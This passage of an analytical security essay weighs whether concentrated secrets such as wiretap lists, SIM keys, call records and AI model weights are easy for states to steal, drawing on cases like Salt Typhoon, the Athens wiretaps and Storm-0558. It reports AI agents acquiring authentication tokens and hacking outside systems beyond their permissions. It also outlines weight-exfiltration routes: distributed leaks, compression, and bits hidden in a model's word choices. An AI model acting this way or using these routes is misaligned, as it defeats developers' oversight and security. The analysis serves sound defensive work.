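Gemalto also cited the documents in its own defence. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve carriers they listed, including the Somali one. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in the documents came from SIM suppliers. The documents also placed Gemalto facilities for writing keys onto cards in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where the company had none at the time, which makes the boast about the "entire network" less credible.

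Gemalto had strong commercial reasons to conclude that its keys were safe, and it spent less than a week investigating events more than four years old. If it found no trace of two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies, that is weak evidence that they were never there. Its claim that 3G and 4G traffic was safe even from someone with the keys is also doubtful. Gemalto reasoned that the thief could not connect to the network, but recording radio traffic doesn't require a connection. The thief would be unable to decrypt the recordings only if the carrier had added its own secret to the calculation of the encryption keys.

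On the main point, however, Gemalto's denial is compatible with the documents. GCHQ's report describes collecting keys in transit, which would not require access to Gemalto's central store. GCHQ's automated search also failed against Pakistani carriers, which were priority targets. Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with those carriers. If Gemalto is right, its central store was not breached, and GCHQ got the keys from batch files that other companies had sent carelessly.

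Carriers also hold the keys, and a GCHQ slide described access to the authentication servers of unnamed carriers. The Intercept had earlier reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency stole about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian carrier. That one company yielded several times as many keys as all the itemised batches in the GCHQ trials combined.

### The AT&T call records

AT&T (2024) reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. According to parts of the filing quoted by JD Supra, intruders had entered an AT&T workspace on another company's cloud platform and copied files between 14 and 25 April. The files contained records of calls and texts from May to October 2022 and from 2 January 2023, but not their content.

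The records covered nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers, as well as customers of smaller companies that resell its service, according to IoT World Today. Some also included the cell site. According to Stanford University's campus notice *AT&T Security Breach*, people with other carriers could be affected if an AT&T customer had called them.

The cloud platform belonged to Snowflake, a data storage company. The intruders logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had collected, some of them years earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). The accounts did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The security company Mandiant investigated and found nothing particularly novel or sophisticated in the campaign.

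Criminals were responsible. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026. In September a court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier who had been stationed in South Korea, to 70 months in prison. KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) reports that AT&T paid the group a $370,000 ransom. That is less than half a cent for each of the more than 100 million customers affected.

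After Moucka's arrest, Wagenius posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The Salt Typhoon hackers had reportedly sought data from Trump's phone and those of Harris's staff, so the extortionists and the suspected state attackers were interested in some of the same people. According to the Justice Department, Wagenius also tried to pass stolen data to a foreign intelligence service (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*).

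The case supports the premise, since one workspace held half a year of records on nearly every customer. But it complicates the argument's conclusion about states, because a small group with old passwords took data that might otherwise have been worth a large intelligence operation. Concentration makes theft easier for everyone, so we should expect all kinds of thieves to go after a concentrated target, not just states.

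### Stores, suppliers and credentials

Security people use "single point" for at least three things: a store that holds everything, a supplier that serves many customers, and a credential that opens many systems.

AT&T's workspace was a store of data, as are a carrier's subscriber database and any complete copy of a model's weights. Someone who can read the whole store gets everything in it, but nothing from the owner's competitors.

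Gemalto supplied SIM cards. Its first response, *Information regarding a report mentioning a hacking of SIM card encryption keys* (2015), described the alleged aim as reaching as many phones as possible, with Gemalto only a means to that end. Breaking into a supplier yields its customers' secrets only if the intruder can reach them there, and Gemalto said its office network did not hold them. GCHQ also did not treat one supplier as enough, and was preparing similar operations against Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor.

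Snowflake was also a supplier, but the thieves did not break into its own systems. They used passwords stolen from its customers to get into the accounts of about 165 of them, less than 2% of the total. This was closer to a series of separate break-ins by the same method than to a single breach. If the thieves had reached the data through Snowflake's own systems, all its other customers might have been exposed as well.

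The data an intruder can reach with a credential depends on the permissions attached to it. US officials said that one administrator account in the Salt Typhoon intrusions could reach more than 100,000 routers. Such an account can give an intruder a single point of access to many separate data stores, even if they are in different buildings.

Wiretap information is less concentrated than the other targets because each carrier has its own intercept platform. An intruder at one carrier can learn only about that carrier's taps. A company that runs intercepts for several carriers, as the FCC's rules allow, would hold some of this information in one place, as would the records of the agency that ordered the taps.

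A thief who copies a model's weights in full has all of them, with no part left to steal from another company. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, but RAND considers this harder to secure than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more people need to know it. The training data is also less concentrated than the weights. RAND says that developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from brokers, and cites a rumour that GPT-4's came to more than 10 TB. The weights are the product of the architecture, the data and the computing used in training, so a thief would find them the hardest part to replace.

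### Many carriers and many copies

Wiretap lists are divided among carriers, so a thief who wants all of them has to break into every carrier. Keeping a model's weights in several places makes them less secure, because each place holds a full copy and the thief needs only one.

Suppose there are *n* places and an attacker has the same chance *p* of success at each, independently of the others. The chance of getting into all of them is

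*p*ⁿ,

and the chance of getting into at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker with a 10% chance of breaking into each of five places has one chance in 100,000 of getting the complete set of wiretap lists, but a 41% chance of getting the model. A sixth carrier would make the complete set even harder to get, while a sixth copy of the weights would raise the chance of getting the model to 47%.

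In practice, the chances are not independent. Carriers buy the same equipment, so a flaw at one may exist at all of them. Copies of a model often run on the same software under the same administrators, so an attacker who fails at one will probably fail at the next. If the places were identical in every way that mattered, the chance would be 10% in both cases. The real figures lie in between and depend on the number of separately defended places rather than the number of machines.

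This makes it hard to say how many copies of a deployed model count. The five settings in which RAND says weights need protection, from training to installation at another organisation's site, are types of place, and each can include many machines. A server with eight processors, each with 192 GB of memory, can hold about 1.5 TB, enough for one copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter. A developer using 8,000 such processors to serve customers could therefore have 1,000 copies in memory at once. An attacker would not get 1,000 independent chances, because the same staff and software would probably manage all of the copies.

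Copies of a model's weights at other companies give a thief something closer to separate chances to steal them. Amazon and Google, for example, both offer Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services, so the weights presumably sit on hardware those companies run. Their defences may well be better than the developer's, but the thief can target whichever company's are weakest.

### The value of half a theft

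How much a thief gains from an interrupted theft depends on the material. A thief with half of a wiretap list still knows that any agent whose number appears on it is under surveillance. But a missing number is much weaker evidence that an agent is not being watched than it would be with the full list. Half of a carrier's subscriber keys are enough to decrypt the traffic of half its phones, because each key works without the others.

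A thief who steals the complete call records of a random half of a carrier's customers gets 75% of the links between customers. A call between two customers appears in both customers' records, so the thief misses it only if neither is in the stolen half, and the chance of that is one in four.

The result is similar if the thief has a random half of the individual records instead. Someone who appears in *k* records as a minister's contact drops out of sight only if all *k* are missing, so the thief finds the contact with a probability of

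1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

The thief has a 97% chance of finding a contact with five records. The thief is more likely to miss people the minister called only once, some of whom may be the most interesting.

Half of a language model's weights are nearly useless on their own, because each layer works on the output of the one before. A thief with only the first half of the layers gets intermediate numbers and no usable text. If the thief has a random half of the weights in every layer, the errors in each layer feed into the next, and the output is likely to be nonsense.

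There are exceptions. Engineers can delete half the weights of some large models with little loss of quality, but they need the complete model to decide which half. Some models are also divided into many specialist blocks, only a few of which work on any given fragment of text, so losing a few blocks might do limited damage. A thief with most of a model could try to train replacements for the missing parts, at a fraction of the original cost if few were missing. A copy half the size of the original can also contain all the weights at lower precision and keep most of the value, because a model stored at two bytes per parameter often works almost as well at one.

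The copying in the AT&T theft lasted twelve days, and the company learned of it on the sixth. If the thieves worked at a steady rate and AT&T had cut them off that day, they would still have got about half the records and, by the calculation above, well over half of what they could learn about who calls whom. A developer who stopped a theft of model weights halfway through would have protected almost all of the model's value, at least for the moment. The weights of a finished model don't change, so a thief who came back later would need only the other half.

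## Who holds privileged access

Very few people at a telephone carrier are officially authorized to start a wiretap. Many more can get into the equipment that runs the wiretaps, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts may not need to compromise anyone who is authorized. The argument's third premise is that few people hold privileged access and that compromising a few of them is enough. Whether this is true depends on whether we count only the people authorized to start wiretaps or everyone who can get into the equipment.

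### The official circle at a carrier

The FCC adopted its rules on intercept staff in 1999. Each carrier must appoint a senior officer or employee to make sure its staff follow CALEA's rules on activating a wiretap. According to the Federal Register, carriers must also tell law enforcement about any unauthorised surveillance on their premises or breach of their intercept security. Under the current wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, they must do so within "a reasonable time upon discovery" and give agencies a contact who can be reached at any time.

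Carriers file these procedures with the FCC before they start service, and again within 90 days of a merger, a divestiture or a change to the procedures. The record-keeping rule, section 1.20004 of the same regulations, requires a signed certification for every interception, authorised or not. The certification includes the phone number, the start time, the officer who presented the order, the type of interception and the employee who oversaw it. These records help investigators work out who did what. Together they also list the intercept targets, so whoever files them can read some of a carrier's most sensitive records.

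The rules set no limit on how many employees may carry out interceptions, and no large American carrier appears to publish the number. Staffing one desk around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A large carrier probably has more, and somewhere in the tens seems a reasonable guess.

### Engineers, vendors and shared accounts

The intercept platform depends on the switches and routers that carry everyone's calls, and many people maintain them. Network engineers change settings and install updates. Equipment makers often repair faults remotely under support contracts, so their staff need accounts too. If the carrier has hired a trusted third party to run its intercepts, that company's staff also have access. Few of these people have a role in the official wiretap procedure, but an intruder who controls the switches can bypass that procedure, as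 happened in the Athens wiretapping of 2004 and 2005.

Counting accounts is also an unreliable way to count the people with access. Several engineers may share an account, and some accounts belong to programs that run scheduled tasks. If ten people share an administrator's password, an attacker can get it by deceiving any one of them, and the logs show only one user.

The administrator account that gave the Salt Typhoon hackers access to more than 100,000 routers may also have had several users. Anne Neuberger described the account at her December 2024 briefing but did not say how many people used it. Cybersecurity Dive and CyberScoop's *White House* both report the number of routers, but she is the only source for it. She did not name the carrier or say whether the account could reach its wiretap systems, and controlling routers, which direct traffic, is not the same as controlling those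 systems.

If the carrier had divided the routers evenly among 100 accounts, each stolen password would have given access to about 1,000 of them, and the engineers could still have done the same work.

CISA and its partner agencies reported that the hackers used compromised devices and trusted connections to move from one network into another. A carrier therefore relies partly on the administrators of every network that has a trusted connection to its own. Cisco Talos, the router maker's security research group, found evidence in only one case that the hackers had probably exploited a flaw in a Cisco product. Cisco has an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with Neuberger's account of hackers who used a valid login.

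### Who can reach the weights

RAND advises cutting the number of people with access to model weights, though its experts disagreed about this. It based the advice on informed opinion, not on data about how often insiders steal. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two were specialists in insider threats.

RAND's requirements for SL3 include interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and most staff could do their work through them. Some research requires direct access to the weights, such as work on how a model represents information internally, but a developer can give those researchers access on a secured machine.

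No frontier developer appears to have published how many people can read its weights, so outsiders can't tell whether any has followed the advice.

In May 2025 Anthropic listed "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls it had introduced for its most capable model. Under a rule like this, one person requests access and another has to approve it, so an attacker who has bribed or deceived one employee still needs a second. CALEA, by contrast, requires only one employee to intervene to start a wiretap. Anthropic's accompanying report describes the measures as protection against non-state attackers, so the company was not claiming they would stop an intelligence service.

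Two-party authorization also applies only to people who request access. The servers that answer customers' questions have to read the weights constantly, so no company could have two employees approve every read. An intruder who took over one of those servers, or the system that records approvals, might reach the weights without requesting approval. A count of people with privileged access should therefore include those who can change these systems, even if they have no permission to copy the weights.

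Contractors can also get more access than a developer intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which let them use Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights and could use the model but not copy it, a distinction RAND wants developers to enforce. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

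### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. They could have helped someone build a data center for training models, but they did not include model weights.

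While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, while Ding was in China he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

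The original indictment, from March 2024, describes how Google found out. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Google's records had contained the evidence, but nobody had connected it with a theft until the company learned of his other job.

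On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the material, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

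On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the trade secret thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for so serious a crime. Ding also has to pay more than $189,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

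After the August ruling, the case is poor evidence that states recruit insiders at AI companies. The court record supports the conclusion that an engineer stole from his employer to advance his own business. The case is better evidence about access, because Ding did not have to break into anything. A two-party rule for weights would not have affected him, since he never asked for weights. A developer also can't limit documents like these to a few dozen people if hundreds of engineers need them to build and run its data centers.

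### Software agents with access

Programs can hold privileged access too. AI developers now use their own models as agents that carry out research and engineering tasks with some independence. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent can carry it out. That month it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a human.

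These figures describe the number of agents and how Anthropic monitors them, but not what the agents have permission to read or change. Some of the agents may be able to reach weights, or none may, so it would be wrong to add 30,000 to the number of holders.

Agents can also sometimes reach more than their permissions allow. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. An authentication token is data that proves to a system that its holder may enter. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

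Even if every agent had access to weights, 30,000 agents would differ from 30,000 employees because many of them are copies of the same model. A misleading document that fools one copy may fool thousands.

### Fifty people or a thousand

The risk of a compromise depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of compromising any given person in a year, independently of the others. If *n* people have access, the chance of compromising at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a hypothetical case where *p* is 0.5%, this is 22% for 50 people and 99% for 1,000.

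If the developer requires two people to approve access, the attacker has to compromise at least two. To get that probability, we also subtract the chance of compromising exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 50 people, the chance that an attacker compromises at least two in a year is 2.6%, so the two-person rule cuts the risk to about an eighth. With 1,000 people, the chance is still 96%, because an attacker can expect to compromise five a year and needs only two.

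Assuming independence is unrealistic, because an intelligence service that wants the weights will target many staff at once. Suppose instead that each year has a 10% chance of a campaign against the whole group. During a campaign, the attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding with each person, and otherwise there is no risk. Each person's average risk is still 0.5% a year, but the results are very different.

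| Yearly chance that the attacker succeeds | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, one person suffices | 22% | 99% |
| Independent risks, two people needed | 2.6% | 96% |
| Occasional campaigns, one person suffices | 9.2% | 10% |
| Occasional campaigns, two people needed | 7.2% | 10% |

Campaigns make it less likely that the attacker compromises anyone in a given year, because the compromises are bunched together. But they make the two-person rule much weaker. With 50 people, the chance of compromising two is nearly three times what it would be if compromises were independent, and in a campaign year it is 72%.

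Cutting the number of people with privileged access to ten would greatly reduce the chance that an attacker compromises at least two of them in a campaign year, to 9%. This supports the RAND experts who wanted very low numbers, at least for a developer that expects a state to attack and requires two approvals. A smaller group would not help against a flaw that gave the attacker everyone's account at once, such as one in their shared login system, because the attacker would then have both approvers' accounts regardless of the group's size.

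### Whether a small circle helps the attacker

Restricting access to a small circle leaves an attacker with fewer people to compromise, which the third premise wrongly treats as an advantage for the attacker. If a developer reduces the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50, the attacker loses 950 possible targets, some of whom were probably easier to bribe or deceive, and gains none, because it could already have targeted the remaining 50.

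Cutting the number of people with access can help the attacker only if it makes those who remain more vulnerable. It might, because the attacker can spend more time and money on each person. In the example with independent risks, however, the yearly chance of compromising each person would have to rise from 0.5% to about 9.5% for the attacker to be as likely to compromise at least one of the 50 as at least one of 1,000. A determined state could achieve that nineteenfold increase, but a developer can also protect 50 people much better than 1,000.

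Cutting the number of people with privileged access can also backfire if the remaining staff get broader permissions to cover the others' work. An attacker who wants all of a carrier's 100,000 routers would much rather face one administrator who controls them all than 100 administrators who control 1,000 each. Overworked staff may also share passwords or approve each other's requests without reading them, so more people have access in practice than officially.

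Limiting privileged access to a few people helps the defender on balance, provided that no single account can do too much. Compromising a few people can be enough for an attacker, usually because their accounts have access to too many systems. The Salt Typhoon hackers needed only one account to reach 100,000 routers, and one would still have been enough if the carrier had employed a thousand other administrators.

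## Whether a theft can be detected afterward

The argument's fourth premise is that copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know it was copied. The owner can detect the theft only from traces such as log entries, unusual traffic or the thief's later use of the material.

After a suspected theft, an owner wants to know whether there was an intruder, what the intruder read, what left the network, and whether the intruder has gone. Each question needs different evidence. One strange login can reveal an intruder. Records of who opened which files can show what the intruder read, but the owner may never have kept them. Traffic records show how much data left the network, but not what it was if the intruder encrypted it. To be sure that an intruder has gone, the owner has to close every way back in, including any that nobody has found. In the best-documented cases, the owners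 only ever answered some of these questions.

### The Athens wiretapping

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, to tap the phones of the Greek government. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from hundreds of pages of testimony to a parliamentary committee. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, several peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Greece's regulator for communications privacy, ADAE, put the number at 106, according to *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* (Smith, 2006).

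In early 2003, Vodafone Greece's Swedish supplier, Ericsson, delivered an upgrade that included the part of a lawful intercept platform that copies calls. Vodafone had not bought the management software, in which employees enter each court order. When a carrier has both parts, an auditor can compare the taps that are running with the taps that staff have requested. A tap that nobody requested is probably illegal. Vodafone had no list of requests for an auditor to compare with the running taps.

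In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, the intruders installed software in three of Vodafone's exchanges, the computers that connect calls. They installed it in a fourth in October. The software sent a copy of each tapped call to one of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones. It stored its list of targets outside the exchange's official register, and it did not appear when technicians checked which programs were running.

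On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally prevented text messages from another carrier from being delivered. An exchange produced an automatic failure report. Vodafone took this for an odd but innocent fault and asked Ericsson to look into it. Ericsson's engineers examined the copies of its memory that the exchange saved at regular intervals and found a list of phone numbers, then the hidden programs, about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone on 4 March, about seven months after the first installation. By then an upgrade had erased the intruders' software from one of the exchanges.

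The saved copies of memory were the best evidence in the case. Investigators used older copies to work out which phones the intruders had tapped and when, and who had called whom for how long. They could not recover what anyone had said, and nobody has found any recordings, so it is unknown how many of the calls the intruders recorded or listened to.

Most of the evidence about who did it is gone. The exchanges kept command logs for only five days because billing data needed the space. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system, which wiped the access logs. There were no backups. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' book for one exchange after the usual six months. According to a state report cited by Prevelakis and Spinellis, the last person to access the exchange before the messaging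 failure had used a visitor's badge.

Vodafone also acted quickly to stop the tapping. Its technicians isolated the software on 7 March, and its chief executive ordered them to remove it the next day. He informed the government only on 10 March, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017). Prevelakis and Spinellis think removing the software almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then switch off the shadow phones before anyone traced them. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, three days before Vodafone touched the software. The intruders may have learned of Ericsson's discovery some other way, or the gap in calls may have been a coincidence.

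The death of Costas Tsalikidis, who ran Vodafone's network planning, made the case harder to resolve. His mother found him hanged in his apartment on 9 March. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a Greek prosecutor found no sign of a crime against him but concluded that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping. His family disputed that it was suicide. Nobody has established that he was involved in the wiretapping.

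ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million for obstructing its investigation and failing to report the software, according to EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*. Vodafone called the penalty illegal and groundless. The Register's *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal* (2007) reported that ADAE also fined Ericsson €7.36 million. ADAE had accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software, but a year later Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of inside help.

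The Greek authorities came to suspect the United States. In February 2015 they issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official who had worked in Athens, according to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015). An unnamed former US intelligence official told the reporter that the NSA had installed the taps with Greek approval to protect the Olympics, and had secretly turned them back on afterwards. The source also claimed that the Greeks had traced signals to the US embassy. But Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote that investigators missed their chance to locate the shadow phones. One of these accounts must be wrong, so there is reason to be careful with the rest of the source's story.

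Vodafone found out which phones an intruder had tapped, but never how much of the conversations the intruder kept. When it removed the software, it lost the chance to find out who had installed it.

### Salt Typhoon and the question of eviction

CISA apparently noticed Salt Typhoon before the American carriers did. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, wrote in January 2025 that its analysts had seen the hackers in federal networks before anyone had connected them with a campaign against carriers. This discovery, together with tips from private companies, led law enforcement to servers the hackers had rented, and the contents of those servers helped uncover the rest of the campaign. Easterly had an interest in crediting her agency, and the carriers may have noticed things they have not made public.

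Estimates of dwell time, how long an intruder is in a network before being found, vary by victim. Cisco Talos reported in February 2025 that in one case the hackers kept access for more than three years. Such a figure is usually a minimum, because investigators can trace an intruder back only as far as the oldest surviving logs.

AT&T and Verizon have said that their networks are now secure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked them for proof. Both companies had hired Mandiant to assess their security and said its analyses confirmed that they had contained the threat, but they would not release the assessments, according to the committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert’s Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*. Cantwell then asked Mandiant for them, and it declined after hearing from both carriers, according to Nextgov's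 *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026).

In a letter of 3 February published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Cantwell asked the committee's chairman to question the two chief executives at a hearing. She cited Senator Mark Warner's warning that the hackers were probably still inside American telephone networks, and a September 2025 advisory from American and allied agencies, which said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers modify routers to keep long-term access. A former head of the FCC's public safety bureau had expressed doubt to the committee that carriers would do enough without strong outside verification.

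According to a footnote in the letter, the carriers claimed attorney-client privilege over Mandiant's reports, although neither had mentioned it when Cantwell's staff asked for them. Companies have reasons to withhold such reports even if their networks are clean. Customers could use them in a lawsuit, and a list of past weaknesses might help the next intruder. So the refusal is poor evidence that the hackers are still in the networks. But without the reports, outsiders have only the carriers' word that the hackers are gone, and a carrier that had missed a way back in would sincerely say the same.

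### The Microsoft signing key

In 2023 hackers linked to China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials. Microsoft could not work out how the group had obtained the key. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government.

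The secret was a key for signing authentication tokens, which Microsoft's email service uses to confirm that a user has logged in. Only Microsoft should have had this key. With a copy, Storm-0558 could sign its own tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for organisations too, so the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

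The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 and 16 June 2023, its security staff saw alerts from a rule they had written to check a log of who was opening messages. Only customers who paid for a more expensive licence could see the log. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its key.

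Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how the key had been stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By the end of the review it still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, so the theft could have happened up to seven years before anyone noticed.

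Microsoft had better evidence that it had shut the hackers out. Almost immediately after it revoked the key, the group began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which it probably would not have done if it could still forge access tokens. The carriers have published no similar evidence about Salt Typhoon.

The signing key is a closer comparison to a subscriber key or a set of weights than a wiretap is, because it could have been stolen in seconds. Microsoft discovered the theft only because the hackers had to present their forged passes to Microsoft's own systems. Thieves with a subscriber key can decrypt recorded radio traffic without contacting the carrier, and thieves with a model's weights can run the model on their own computers. Neither has to do anything that the owner could observe. Gemalto's failure to find GCHQ in the networks that held its keys therefore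 does not show whether the keys were stolen.

### What gave the known intrusions away

These cases are also evidence against the premise, since somebody found all of them, including some by very capable intruders.

| Intrusion | What gave it away | Time from first known access to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Athens wiretapping | Undelivered text messages | Seven months |
| Storm-0558 | An alert at the State Department | One month |
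| AT&T call records | Someone who claimed to have them | Five days |
| Linwei Ding at Google | His appearance before investors in Beijing | 19 months |
| Salt Typhoon | Traces in federal networks | Over three years in the longest known case |

In most of these cases, the discovery depended on something other than the owner's own security monitoring, which makes the record less reassuring. The exceptions include the State Department, which was guarding its own mailboxes but not the key, and apparently the FBI, whose 2026 investigation began with abnormal log entries.

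The table also includes only detected intrusions. Suppose that state attackers broke into 100 networks and the owners found 40 of the intrusions, after seven months on average. The public would see 40 cases with an average dwell time of seven months, just as it would if there had been only 40 intrusions and the owners had found them all in the same average time. Researchers cannot distinguish between these two situations by studying known cases.

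The telephone cases may also make thieves of model weights seem easier to catch than they are. To listen to a prime minister, an intruder has to stay in the network, update the list of targets and avoid mistakes for as long as the operation lasts. If the chance of a revealing mistake is 5% a month, the chance of at least one in two years is 71%. Someone copying weights can leave once the copy is finished, unless they also want the next model. If that takes ten days, the chance of a revealing mistake at the same rate is less than 2%. The thief's main difficulty is moving a large amount of data unnoticed.

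### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so for *S* bytes at *r* bits per second,

*t* = 8*S* / *r*.

Applied to the sizes estimated earlier, with one byte per parameter for Mistral Large 4, this gives the following times.

| Material | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
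| Intercept target list | 1 MB | Under a second | Under a hundredth of a second |
| Subscriber keys | 1.6 GB | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| One day of call records | 27 GB | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
| Model weights | 1.05 TB | 9.7 days | 2.3 hours |
| 185 days of call records | 5 TB | 46 days | 11 hours |

A thief can copy a wiretap list before anyone could react. Copying model weights at the slower speed takes more than nine days, which gives the developer time to notice. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, is meant to force the thief to use the slower speed. Anthropic included an early version among the security controls it announced in May 2025. The limit is most useful together with monitoring, because somebody has to be watching during those nine days to notice the copying.

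The AT&T theft shows that moving a large amount of data does not by itself set off an alarm. If the thieves moved 5 TB uncompressed in twelve days, they averaged about 39 Mbit/s. At that speed, they could have copied a model the size of Mistral Large 4 in two and a half days. AT&T learned of the theft when someone claimed to have the records. The data was on another company's platform, where AT&T may not have been monitoring traffic closely.

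A strict limit also makes it hard to run a business. A 10 Mbit/s connection carries 108 GB a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that serve models to customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers. The developer also has to copy new models to other sites and to cloud partners, and waiting ten days each time would be impractical. So the developer makes exceptions, and an intruder who controls an account with an exception can send the weights out in what looks like a routine transfer.

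Limits on individual machines are weaker still. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server's share of a 1.05 TB model would be 105 MB, which takes 84 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the facility. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) mainly warns that compression shortens the transfer too. No network limit stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

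### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Even if a developer blocks every other route for stolen data, it still has to send the model's answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server that produces those answers could hide pieces of the weights in the text. Where the model would pick at random among several plausible next words, the intruder could choose one that encodes a bit of stolen data, for example using one of two equally good words for a 1 and the other for a 0. A customer working with the intruder could then extract the bits, while other readers would see an ordinary answer.

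Such a channel is slow. At one bit per fragment of text, leaking the weights in the example would take 8.4 trillion fragments. But a popular service produces a lot of text, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to slow the leak further.

The researchers' method works because a server calculates its random choices from a starting number, called a seed. If the developer knows the seed, it can rerun the same request on a separate, trusted machine and check whether the server picked the words it should have. But even an uncompromised server can produce different words, because tiny rounding differences between processors can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each choice was under this normal variation, and flagged those it could not plausibly explain.

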